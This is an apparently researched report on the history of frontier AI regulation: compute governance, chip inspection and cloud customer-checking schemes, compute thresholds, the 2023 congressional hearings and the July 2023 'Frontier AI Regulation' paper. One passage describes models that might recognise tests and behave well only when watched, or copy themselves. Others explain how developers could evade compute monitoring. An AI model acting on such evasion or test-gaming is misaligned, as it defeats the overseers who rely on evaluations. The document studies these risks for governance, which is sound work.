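Anderljung's secondment is the only move in the table into the British civil service. According to his GovAI staff biography, he was a senior AI policy specialist and advised on the country's approach to regulating AI. He and Jonas Schuett spent a few months of spring 2022 in the Cabinet Office's Brexit Opportunities Unit. Jacob Rees-Mogg was the minister for "Brexit Opportunities and Government Efficiency" from February to September of that year, a title that does not suggest he wanted new rules. The posting put two people who would later co-write the July paper inside government while it was working out its policy on AI regulation, more than a year before the prime minister announced the AI summit.

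### The Policy Team of August 2022

Anderljung announced a Policy Team at GovAI on 1 August 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He wrote that the field needed more rigorous work on what governments and AI companies should do "in the next few years" to prepare for advanced AI. Anderljung led the team, and its other two members were Schuett and Heim. They expected their work to matter most to the American, British and European governments and to AI companies. The team would do some advising and advocacy, but GovAI intended to leave much of that to others.

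The team chose three subjects, which it called "bets":

- Compute governance asked whether computing power was a good point at which to monitor or restrict AI, and whether officials could use it to pick out high-risk systems for close scrutiny. Heim specialised in this.
- Corporate governance, Schuett's specialism, covered how the leading companies should manage risk, how a board should oversee its executives and how to set up an ethics board.
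- AI regulation asked which rules of the day would help with the risks of more advanced systems, and whether foundation models should be a target of regulation.

One of the team's methods was "back-chaining", or starting from a desirable outcome, such as an effective international treaty, and working backwards to what a government would have to do now. Another was to prepare for a particular event, for instance an American investment in AI on the scale of the Apollo programme. The team also wanted to define intermediate goals, such as getting outside experts to examine the most powerful models without helping the models' capabilities to spread.

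GovAI had described its work differently a few years earlier. In the Future of Life Institute's *Governing AI* (2018), Leung described a research programme that included China's ambitions in AI and the relations between private firms and governments. On its website in early 2019, GovAI said that it produced foundational research, such as mapping the considerations that should direct the field. Dafoe had asked in his agenda when the state "would and should" become involved in AI companies. By 2022 GovAI was asking which systems a regulator should cover and what it should require of them, and a civil servant could use the answers.

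The change began before the team existed. GovAI sent recommendations to the European Commission in 2020, during a consultation on the Commission's plans for AI. In October 2021 Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Anderljung, O'Keefe and others published a review of the powers that the American government already had over AI. It gave the legal basis of each power and assessed whether it could plausibly apply to AI in future. GovAI told the critic on the forum in 2021 that its research had been fairly foundational but had become more concrete over the past year or two. It described its policy work as cautious, and wrote that it "has seldom passed judgment on whether there should be more or less regulation". In 2023 four people who gave GovAI as an affiliation signed a paper that plainly called for more regulation.

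GovAI's economists and survey researchers continued its older kind of research. In a later job advertisement, *Policy Team Project Manager*, GovAI called concrete recommendations to regulators and companies "one way" of pursuing its mission. But from August 2022 it had staff whose main job was to produce them, and it was recruiting more. It hoped to add two research scholars to the team straight away and planned to work with its three-month fellows as well.

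The announcement included the reasoning that leads to a compute threshold, since a regulator who wants to use computing power to identify risky systems has to decide how much of it makes a system count as risky. It did not include a licence or a figure for the threshold.

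## 2018 to early 2023: computing power as a point of control

The case for governing AI through computing power came from outside Oxford, more than four years before GovAI's Policy Team took it up. In March 2018, Tim Hwang, a research affiliate at the MIT Media Lab, complained in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) that most accounts of AI mentioned chips only as what had made recent progress possible. He thought hardware also gave governments a "tangible point of control", because it comes from fewer places than software and data, is easier to monitor and makes rules harder to evade.

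Hwang's conclusion lists export controls, trade and industrial policy, and technical standards as ways to use this control, but not a compute threshold or a duty to report training runs. He also warned that the opportunity might not last, because researchers were looking for ways to train models on fewer examples, and a chip shortage would give them a reason to look harder.

### Four properties

The fullest version of the argument came six years later, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Sastry, Heim and colleagues credited Hwang as among the first to see the importance of computing power. They argued that four properties made it easier for governments to control than the other things a developer needs (data, algorithms and skilled people).

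Large amounts of computing power are hard to hide. Amazon had announced a supercomputer with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A data centre for such a machine can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and it needs permits and a power supply. Satellite images show most of these buildings, though an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. An inspector who finds the building still doesn't know what the chips in it are doing.

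Access to computing power is easy to deny. Whoever holds a chip can disconnect everyone else from it, and a cloud company, which rents out chips over the internet, can close a customer's account. Nobody can cut off access to an algorithm once it is public. The American government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Officials can also measure computing power, because they can count chips and each type of chip has a known speed and memory. There is no comparable measure of a researcher's talent, since even citation counts tend to favour older researchers and vary between fields.

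Finally, very few companies make the chips. One Dutch firm, ASML, builds all the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs over 90% of the graphics processors that data centres use. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power outside China. ASML's machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a country that loses access to them can't quickly build its own. The United States relied on this when it imposed export controls in October 2022.

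Sastry and colleagues rated each input, and the finished model, on the four properties:

| Property | Computing power | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to detect | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Easy to deny | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Easy to count | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

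A finished model is a file that a thief can copy, and it is much harder to detect than the chips that trained it. A government that wants to use computing power to control the most capable models therefore has to act before or during training.

The paper describes twelve possible uses of computing power in policy. Some are mild, such as asking cloud companies to report very large computing jobs. Others would limit how many chips an owner can connect, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. The authors disagreed about which of the twelve, if any, were desirable. They warned that compute governance could threaten privacy, leak trade secrets and concentrate power, and advised governments to leave small-scale computing alone.

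Five of the 19 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, four listed GovAI, and four listed Cambridge institutions. The Oxford group accounted for at least seven, counting everyone with a past or present tie to FHI or GovAI.

### How the idea reached GovAI

Two months after Hwang's paper, Amodei and Hernandez of OpenAI published "AI and Compute", which gave policy researchers a trend they could use and was the source of the three-and-a-half-month doubling time in Dafoe's agenda.

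In 2020 Miles Brundage, by then at OpenAI, led a large group of authors from companies, universities and non-profits in writing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*. They wanted AI developers to make claims about their systems that other people could check. On hardware, they recommended secure chips for AI, a trial in which a company would measure in detail the computing power used for a single project, and more public funding for academics' computing. The proposals were mainly voluntary steps for developers and funders, though the authors said that laws and their enforcement were also very important.

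In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone at Cambridge and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that governments lacked detailed and timely information about AI and should pay for systematic measurement of its capabilities and effects. Their proposal was broader than compute governance. One of their examples was analyzing research publications to identify a country's strengths.

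*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) improved the measurement of training compute with a dataset that went back decades. Open Philanthropy funded Jaime Sevilla, and Lennart Heim did part of the work on a summer fellowship at Stanford in 2021. The acknowledgements include Hernandez, Clark and several people from GovAI, among them Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel.

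The data showed training compute doubling about every six months since 2010, slower than OpenAI's estimate but much faster than chips were improving. According to Sastry and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys doubles only every two to two and a half years. Most of the growth therefore came from buying more chips. This strengthens the case for compute governance, because few organisations can afford to keep up, and a regulator can find them.

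Heim had begun this work before he joined GovAI's Policy Team. In 2023 GovAI put considerable effort into studying whether and where hardware could serve as a policy tool, and published papers on more efficient computing and on checks by cloud companies. Heim left the staff within about a year.

### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and then by six. Parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training data. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

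Chinchilla, a 2022 language model from DeepMind, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives an estimate of 5.9 × 10^23 operations for its training. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists 5.76 × 10^23, about 2% lower.

Now suppose that a company trains a model of the same size on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24

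For a model with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the sum is:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

| Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 63% | 6.3% |
| 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 times | 38% |

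A threshold of 10^25 would cover only the 405-billion-parameter model, and a threshold of 10^26 would cover none of the models. The developer could stay under 10^25 by stopping training after about 4.1 trillion tokens, but the model would probably be weaker. It would have to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens to pass 10^26.

This calculation covers one training run. It leaves out earlier experiments and the computing needed when people later use the model.

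### Shavit's scheme for checking a training run

Yonadav Shavit, at Harvard, asked how a government could catch a developer that broke a rule and lied about its computations, even if the developer was another government with skilled hackers. He compared the problem to nuclear inspection. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks which purpose a country is using them for.

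Shavit's scheme starts with the chip's firmware, its built-in control software, which briefly pauses the chip's work at random moments and copies the part of the model's weights that is in memory. It then calculates a hash of this copy, a short code that in practice no other set of weights would produce, and stores the hash where the owner cannot change it. The timing has to be random because an owner who knew when the copy was coming could swap in false weights just beforehand.

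The developer also has to keep a transcript of the training, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the developer must produce the transcript of the run that led to it. Repeating the whole run would take as much computing power as the original, so the inspector repeats a few short stretches and checks that the results match. These stretches run on chips that both sides trust and that have no outside connection, so the inspector never sees the developer's data. The inspector can then check the transcript against the rules, which might limit total training compute or ban certain training data.

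None of this works if the developer owns chips that the inspectors do not know about. Fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips in 2023. Shavit proposed that a group of governments should record every chip from factory to owner and update the record at each resale. Inspectors would pick chips at random from the record, confirm that the owner still had them, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering.

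His formula gives the number of chips inspectors would have to examine. Suppose the owner of 100,000 H100 chips secretly wants to do a run of almost 10^25 operations within 30 days. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that takes about 3,800 chips, nearly 4% of the stock. If each of those chips saves a hash every ten days on average, about 95% of them will hold at least one after a month. A chip picked at random from the whole stock then has a 3.6% chance of revealing the run. To have a 90% chance of catching it, inspectors need to examine about 63 chips a month, or 770 a year. The guarantee applies only to runs of at least twice the permitted size, because a hash saved before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation.

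Smaller runs are harder to catch because they use fewer chips. The same owner would face about 24,000 inspections a year if the aim were to catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Shavit assumed there were ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and calculated that catching runs of 10^25 operations anywhere in the world would take 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector could manage 1,000, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

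The transcript check is the weakest part. Researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods, and Shavit needed a stronger one that did not yet exist. The firmware also can't distinguish training a model from simulating the climate, so some chips would have to be exempt. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the necessary security features. Shavit presented the scheme as a set of engineering problems, and said that it would have to offer weaker guarantees if engineers couldn't solve them.

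### Checks on cloud customers

American export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but not from renting them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan of the Harvard Kennedy School and Heim proposed that cloud companies identify their largest customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. The scheme needed no new hardware, and they acknowledged that Microsoft and other researchers had already suggested it.

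Under their scheme, the checks would apply only to very large customers. They suggested starting at about the amount of computing that had trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Cloud companies charge for each hour of each chip, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its data. As a customer approached the threshold, the company would ask for:

- proof that the business exists, and the names of its directors;
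- the identity of anyone who controls it or owns at least a quarter of it;
- the purpose of the computing.

The cloud company would compare the answers with government lists, watch for changes in how the customer used the chips and report customers who matched a high-risk description. It would refuse service where the law required. Egan and Heim saw this as more flexible than an export ban, because a cloud company can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't recall a chip from abroad.

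The company would have to review its accounts often. At full speed, the 20,000 chips in Amazon's supercomputer would pass 10^25 operations in about six days and 10^26 in about 58 days. Real training is slower, but a company that reviewed its accounts every three months could still miss an entire training run.

American regulators hardly enforced the banks' reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, but so did evasion, as customers split their money into amounts below the $10,000 reporting threshold. An AI developer could divide its work among several cloud companies in the same way. Egan and Heim wanted those companies to share information about customers, which would require guidance on competition law.

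A customer's false statement of purpose would be harder to deal with. Training a model and running one for millions of users both take a great deal of computing, and some cloud services are built so that the provider cannot see what a customer is running. Egan and Heim thought that the type of cluster, the connections between chips and the hours of use would often distinguish training from running. They acknowledged that checking a customer's stated purpose without invading its privacy needed more research.

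### What thresholds miss

These tools all depend on a link between training compute and danger, which better algorithms weaken. If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the compute, a dangerous model may fall well below a threshold that would once have covered it. Shavit answered that the most worrying models are probably those at the frontier, which will still need very large training runs. That is a good answer for the first developer to reach a dangerous capability, but it doesn't address a developer that reaches it a few years later with much less compute.

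Egan and Heim wanted governments to review the threshold regularly. They thought it might have to fall as algorithms improved, or rise if society became better at coping with the risks. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), a GovAI forecast, gives median estimates of 165 models above 10^25 operations and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. With a fixed threshold, the number of models covered would grow faster each year and could overwhelm the officials who have to examine them. Raising the threshold would reduce their workload, but it would also exempt more of the efficient models that worry the critics.

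*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways to improve a model after its main training run, all of which a training threshold can miss. Developers can let the model reason at length before it answers, have it write many answers and keep the best, or use a large model to teach a smaller one. They can also fine-tune an existing model, which means training it a little further on chosen material, typically with less than 1% of the original computing.

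Longer reasoning and repeated attempts are forms of inference scaling, which means giving a model more computing power while it is in use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine training thresholds altogether, because a model below the threshold might perform as well as one above it. The gains are limited, and someone who gave a model like GPT-4 100,000 times as much computing power for each answer might be unable to use most of it well without substantial further research. Counting this computing power toward the threshold would create a new problem, because the same model could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. The paper also discusses adding a lower threshold for some systems alongside the one at 10^26.

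GovAI's research for 2025 included the effects of inference scaling on governance. Sastry and colleagues had already noted that many copies of a small model, working in parallel, can sometimes match a larger one. They also cited Amazon's estimate that running finished models took 90% of its AI computing. Inference at that scale still needs data centres and cloud accounts, so a government could watch for it even if training thresholds stopped working. It would be much less likely to notice one person running a downloaded model on a few chips.

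Distributed training, in which a developer spreads one run over many sites, mostly makes runs harder to detect. The total number of operations stays about the same, or rises if the work becomes less efficient, so an honest developer would still know when it had passed the threshold. But a developer trying to hide a run could avoid using a data centre large enough to show up on satellite images, or a single account that a cloud company would question. To catch several owners secretly sharing a run, Shavit proposed inspecting all of them as if they were one owner, which requires far more inspections.

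Sara Hooker, who led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in "On the Limits of Compute Thresholds" in 2024 that the relationship between computing power and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed compute threshold to work. She called such thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" in a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended a more limited role for compute thresholds. They saw a threshold as a first filter that picks out models for closer examination. They said it was not sufficient by itself, and that tests of what a model can do would supplement it. They also thought regulators might eventually use "effective compute", which adjusts the number of operations for improvements in algorithms, or take account of how many people use a model.

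A compute threshold used as a first filter can include some harmless models, because the result is some extra paperwork and testing for their developers. Missing a dangerous model is more serious because, unless another rule applies, nobody has to run the test that would reveal the danger. Cheaper training and inference scaling make it more likely that a dangerous model will fall below the threshold.

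## January to June 2023: licensing and model testing become public proposals

At the start of 2023, American guidance on AI safety was voluntary. In January, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, published an AI Risk Management Framework that companies were not legally required to follow. By the end of June, witnesses had asked Congress for licences, mandatory reports on large training runs and safety tests before release.

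### March: tracking hardware, and the pause letter

Jason Matheny, the president of the research organisation RAND, had previously worked at FHI. On 8 March, in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (Matheny, 2023), he advised the Senate's homeland security committee to "consider" a regulatory framework for AI. He also wanted officials to classify AI hardware as critical infrastructure and to consider rules for tracking where it goes and what people use it for. His proposals were a cautious form of compute governance and did not include a licence.

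Under questioning, Matheny urged special caution about open-sourcing large language models, since anyone can download and misuse them (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-25*). A recent example was Meta's LLaMA. Meta had announced it on 24 February and offered it only to researchers who applied, but according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted it on several websites within a week.

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Eight days later, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories called on all AI companies to pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, in a way that outsiders could verify. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the companies did not do this quickly. By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

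The signatories also wanted measures that would outlast the pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, outside auditing, and legal liability for harm. Much of this resembles the 2023 agenda, but the signatories did not propose licensing.

The letter's ties to the Oxford group are indirect. None of the prominent signatories gave FHI or GovAI as an affiliation, although a few worked elsewhere at Oxford University. The letter cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to support its claim about the risks. Its signatories included Jaan Tallinn, whose money had reached GovAI through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Shahar Avin and Gillian Hadfield, who later co-wrote the July paper.

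### April: Matheny asks for licences

Matheny called for licensing on 19 April, at a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity. Its chairman, Joe Manchin, had asked what Congress could do about AI that it had failed to do about the internet. "I think we need a licensing regime," Matheny replied (Senate Armed Services Committee, *The State of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications*, hearing transcript, 2023). He wanted it to cover the models, the computing power behind them and the trained models that companies were releasing openly. Models above a certain size and capability would need security guarantees before deployment and could not be shared freely around the world. He did not say which agency would issue the licences, or whether a company would need one before training a model.

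In his written statement for the same hearing, *Artificial Intelligence*, Matheny (2023) did not propose licensing models, but he was much more specific about reporting. He proposed using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Companies would have to report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 "bit operations" and models with more than 100 billion parameters. He offered these numbers as examples. He also wanted the Pentagon's cloud suppliers to check customers' identities before letting them train large models.

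Senator Mike Rounds then asked about the pause letter. Matheny thought a verifiable international pause was "close to impossible", and he wasn't sure democracies would use the time well. He thought the best argument for a pause was that American companies needed to secure their models against theft. The two other witnesses, from the software companies Palantir and Shift5, also opposed a pause.

Matheny and the signatories of the pause letter both wanted the government to track large amounts of computing power and regulate the strongest models, but they disagreed about whether development should stop in the meantime. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) overstated this difference by presenting the letter as the opposite of what Matheny wanted.

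### What 51 experts agreed on

Meanwhile, GovAI was asking specialists what AI companies should do. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations to take a survey between 26 April and 8 May. Fifty-one (55.4%) replied. All seven authors worked at GovAI.

The survey had 50 statements about "AGI labs", meaning companies trying to build AI as capable as people across a wide range of tasks, or doing similar research. Respondents rated each statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average over all 50 was 1.39, and no statement had a negative average.

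| Most support | Average | Least support | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assess risks before deployment | 1.9 | Notify other labs | 0.4 |
| Test for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 | Avoid jumps in capability | 0.6 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 | Let labs scrutinise one another | 0.7 |
| Restrict unsafe uses | 1.8 | Notify people who may be affected | 0.9 |
| Have people attack the model to find its flaws (red teaming) | 1.8 | Notify a government body before deployment | 0.9 |

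In each row on the left, 98% of respondents agreed at least somewhat. Respondents disagreed most often with avoiding jumps in capability (16.2%). People who worked at AI companies agreed more strongly on average (1.54) than those in civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16), though the differences on individual statements were not statistically significant.

Schuett and colleagues chose people for their knowledge of AI safety and governance and their likelihood of taking part, so these percentages do not describe AI researchers in general. The field was small and closely connected, which makes near-unanimity less impressive than it would be in a random sample. The statements also came largely from companies' existing practices and commitments, and from proposals in the field's own literature.

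The ranking of the answers is more informative than the overall level of support. Even in a friendly sample, people were noticeably less keen on telling a government about a model before deployment than on testing it, and reporting to government is one of the five measures in the 2023 agenda. The survey was about what companies should do, so a respondent could support every test on the list and still oppose a law requiring them. Schuett and colleagues did consider legislation, though. In their simple model, companies try out practices, the best ones become standards, and legislators later write the standards into law.

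### May: the companies ask for regulation

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified on 16 May before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. He suggested a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape, and independent auditors would check that companies met them. The next day, the Center for a New American Security published its researchers' reactions, which highlighted his support for licensing (CNAS 2023). Matheny had asked for licensing almost four weeks earlier, but Altman ran a company that would need a licence.

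On 22 May, Altman and two of his co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published "Governance of Superintelligence" on OpenAI's website. They thought the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect AI projects above a threshold of capability or computing power. They believed less capable models, including open-source ones, should stay free of licences and audits. Microsoft followed within days with "Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future", which proposed licences for the developers of highly capable models and for the data centres that run them.

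None of these company authors belonged to the Oxford group, though OpenAI employed several people who did. Yonadav Shavit co-wrote the July paper while he was a contractor for OpenAI, and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was also a co-author. Oxford ideas could have reached both companies through such people.

Anderljung and colleagues cited earlier discussions of licensing in their July paper. In a footnote, they quoted Matheny's reply to Manchin at length and pointed to Microsoft's blueprint and the hearing of 16 May. They also cited two American polls on whether a regulator should approve certain AI systems in advance, as the Food and Drug Administration does with drugs. Support was 52% in January 2022 and 70% in April 2023.

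Both polls found a majority for approval in advance, but the 18-point difference between them doesn't show that support rose. Different organisations ran the polls, and a change of wording can easily move an answer that far. The date of the first poll is also doubtful, because the paper's reference list gives the source as a 2023 publication. If the poll took place in January 2023, both polls came after ChatGPT's release and neither shows what Americans thought before it.

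On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Extinction risk from AI was a familiar subject at Oxford, but the statement did not propose any policy.

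### Capability and inclination

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, explained what to test for and what to do with the results, which Altman's idea of testing still needed. Two of its 21 authors, Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung, listed GovAI as their affiliation. Four more had ties to the Oxford group, including Allan Dafoe and Toby Shevlane of Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind employed ten of the 21. Seven of the 21 also co-wrote the July paper.

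"Model evaluation for extreme risks" divided the tests into two kinds. A dangerous-capability evaluation checks what harm a model could do if someone misused it or if it pursued a harmful goal itself. An alignment evaluation checks whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. For a model that helps programmers, testers could measure capability by asking it to find and exploit a weakness in a practice network. To examine its alignment, they might give it ordinary programming work and look for flaws it had inserted on purpose, or pose as criminals and see whether it refused to help.

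Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities a model could have: cyberattack, deception, persuasion, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, building AI systems, awareness of its own situation, and spreading copies of itself. They were concerned with extreme harm, on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a developer should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause such harm if it were misused or had the wrong goals. Releasing such a model would require very strong controls against misuse and very strong evidence from alignment tests.

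The results would affect decisions at several points:

1. Before a large training run, the developer tests smaller or earlier models and tries to forecast what the new one will be able to do.
2. During training, it repeats the tests at regular intervals. A worrying result should lead it to delay or pause the run, find the cause, change the training method or settle for a weaker model.
3. Before release, it assesses the risk, with outside researchers and independent auditors also examining the model. It may then withhold the model or release it with restrictions.
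4. After release, it widens access gradually, watches for unexpected behaviour and tests again when it changes the model.

They added that under a mature system of regulation, a risky training run might need approval from an outside auditor or a regulator. That approval would be a licence for a single run, granted on the basis of test results.

Shevlane and colleagues left open how bad a result must be before a company has to stop. The alignment tests could also fail, because a model with enough awareness of its situation, a capability on their own list, could tell a test from real use and behave well only in the test. Capability tests can fail because users may get more out of a model than its testers did, which is one reason Shevlane and colleagues gave for continuing to test after release.

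According to the GovAI survey, some companies were already running dangerous-capability evaluations, and the Alignment Research Center, an American non-profit, was working on a standard for them. Paul Christiano of that centre co-wrote the May paper. The Oxford group therefore contributed to the argument for basing decisions on such tests rather than to the first tests themselves. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents, still cites Shevlane and colleagues for the framework and describes dangerous-capability evaluations as central to understanding catastrophic risk. It also cites work by other researchers in which 11 of 32 systems could already copy themselves.

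### June: a figure for the threshold

Matheny testified to Congress again on 22 June, this time before the House science committee. In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny 2023), he asked for risk assessments before training, and for safety evaluations and red teaming before deployment. He wanted NIST to have enough money to continue its work on risk management and international standards. He repeated his reporting proposal, but his example for training runs was now 10^26 operations, the figure that the July paper and the executive order later used.

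The change from April may be smaller than it looks, because American export rules count one calculation on 16-bit numbers as 16 bit operations. If Matheny used that convention, his April figure equals about 6 × 10^25 ordinary operations, somewhat below the June figure.

His other two examples, which he did not change, would have covered many more companies. The owner of a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would have had to report it, although at 10^15 operations per second per chip, the cluster would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10^26 operations. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion parameters, would have passed the limit on model size, and its training used well under 1% of that number of operations.

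Counting the licensing proposal in his April testimony, Matheny had now publicly proposed all five measures of the 2023 agenda, two weeks before the July paper appeared. He gave Congress only a few lines on each, without working out what a safety standard should contain or when a licence would be justified. The dates also don't establish who influenced whom, because the paper's authors had already held a workshop on a draft before they published it.

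## The July 2023 paper, argument by argument

Anderljung and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety* on 6 July 2023. The 24 authors gave reasons for the measures that Matheny had only outlined to Congress, suggested which ones governments could start on immediately, and explained at length what they were unsure about.

### Who wrote it

Four of the paper's 24 authors listed GovAI as an affiliation. Eight listed an AI company or its research lab: four OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere. The others came from universities, think tanks and other non-profits, except for two lawyers at the American firm Akin Gump Strauss Hauer & Feld.

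Ten of the authors had a tie to the Oxford group at some point, though Jess Whittlestone's may date from after the paper:

| Author | Affiliation in July 2023 | Tie to the Oxford group |
|---|---|---|
| Markus Anderljung | GovAI; Center for a New American Security | Current |
| Anton Korinek | Brookings Institution; University of Virginia; GovAI | Current |
| Jonas Schuett | GovAI | Current |
| Robert Trager | GovAI; University of California, Los Angeles | Current |
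| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Helped found and lead GovAI |
| Cullen O'Keefe | OpenAI | Wrote GovAI reports; affiliate by 2020 |
| Miles Brundage | OpenAI | FHI researcher; GovAI affiliate in 2020 |
| Joslyn Barnhart | Google DeepMind | Visited GovAI in 2019 and 2020 |
| Tantum Collins | Harvard University | GovAI affiliate in 2020 |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | GovAI affiliate by 2026 |

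The authors did not contribute equally. Joining the workshop on the draft counted towards authorship. All six lead authors helped to set the paper's direction, but only Anderljung, Leung and O'Keefe are credited with writing and research. Barnhart, Korinek and Whittlestone are credited with editing and detailed input. Two of the three main writers worked for OpenAI, and all three had worked with GovAI.

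The paper includes a note under the authors' names that "inclusion as an author does not entail endorsement of all claims in the paper". This was more than a formality for at least one of the 24, Sara Hooker of Cohere, who published her attack on fixed compute thresholds the following year.

Anderljung and colleagues addressed bias again in a summary for GovAI's website. They wrote that company researchers have special expertise, but that their involvement naturally makes people suspect the paper of favouring companies. They called this suspicion "healthy" and asked readers to take little for granted.

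Anderljung and colleagues revised the paper three times, most recently on 7 November 2023, about a week after President Biden signed his executive order. The 11 July update restored a missing footnote and put the six lead authors in alphabetical order. The November abstract is identical to the one OpenAI published on 6 July. It covers the three problems, the building blocks, the licensing option and the main safety standards, so the core of the proposal was public almost four months before the executive order.

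### Dangerous abilities that nobody predicted

The paper's case for regulating models, as well as their uses, starts from three problems: the "unexpected capabilities problem", the "deployment safety problem" and the "proliferation problem".

A language model's average error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as its developer adds data, parameters and computing power, but its skill at a particular task can improve much more suddenly. Researchers had seen such jumps in unscrambling words, answering questions in Farsi and modular arithmetic. The authors reasoned that dangerous skills could also appear without warning. A foundation model also has so many possible uses that nobody can test them all.

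That spring, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo had argued that such jumps were a "mirage" produced by the way researchers scored the models. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its accuracy on each step rises evenly, from 50% to 70% to 90%, its share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% and then jumps to 35%.

In an appendix, "Frontier AI Regulation" replied that all-or-nothing scores are often the ones that matter. People care whether a self-driving car crashes, for example. A forecaster would also have to know in advance which gradual measure to watch, and the choice is often unclear. If a model is asked to divide 100 by 4, an answer of 26 is numerically closer than 400, but 400 is arguably the smaller mistake because the model has only multiplied instead of dividing.

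This reply is good enough for the policy argument, because a regulator has a problem whenever nobody can predict what a model will be able to do, whatever the reason. But it makes the argument depend on how well capabilities can be forecast. "Frontier AI Regulation" calls for more research on predicting capabilities, and if that research succeeded, this part of its case would become weaker.

A model's abilities can also change after release. Users found that GPT-3 and similar models solved more problems when told to think step by step. A model may do better with a calculator or a search engine, and a customer can fine-tune it on specialised material. Faults can also go unnoticed for years, as when a user discovered, years after OpenAI released GPT-3, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. A developer that tests only the bare model before release could miss what people will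 later do with it.

The evidence therefore supports testing before release, but it also shows that such testing will miss some abilities. The authors acknowledged that gradually releasing models to more users had been one of the main ways of finding out what they could do. They quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saying that a company has to deploy a model to a million people before discovering some of the model's abilities. The authors therefore wanted rules to apply during development, at release and afterwards.

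### Safeguards that fail

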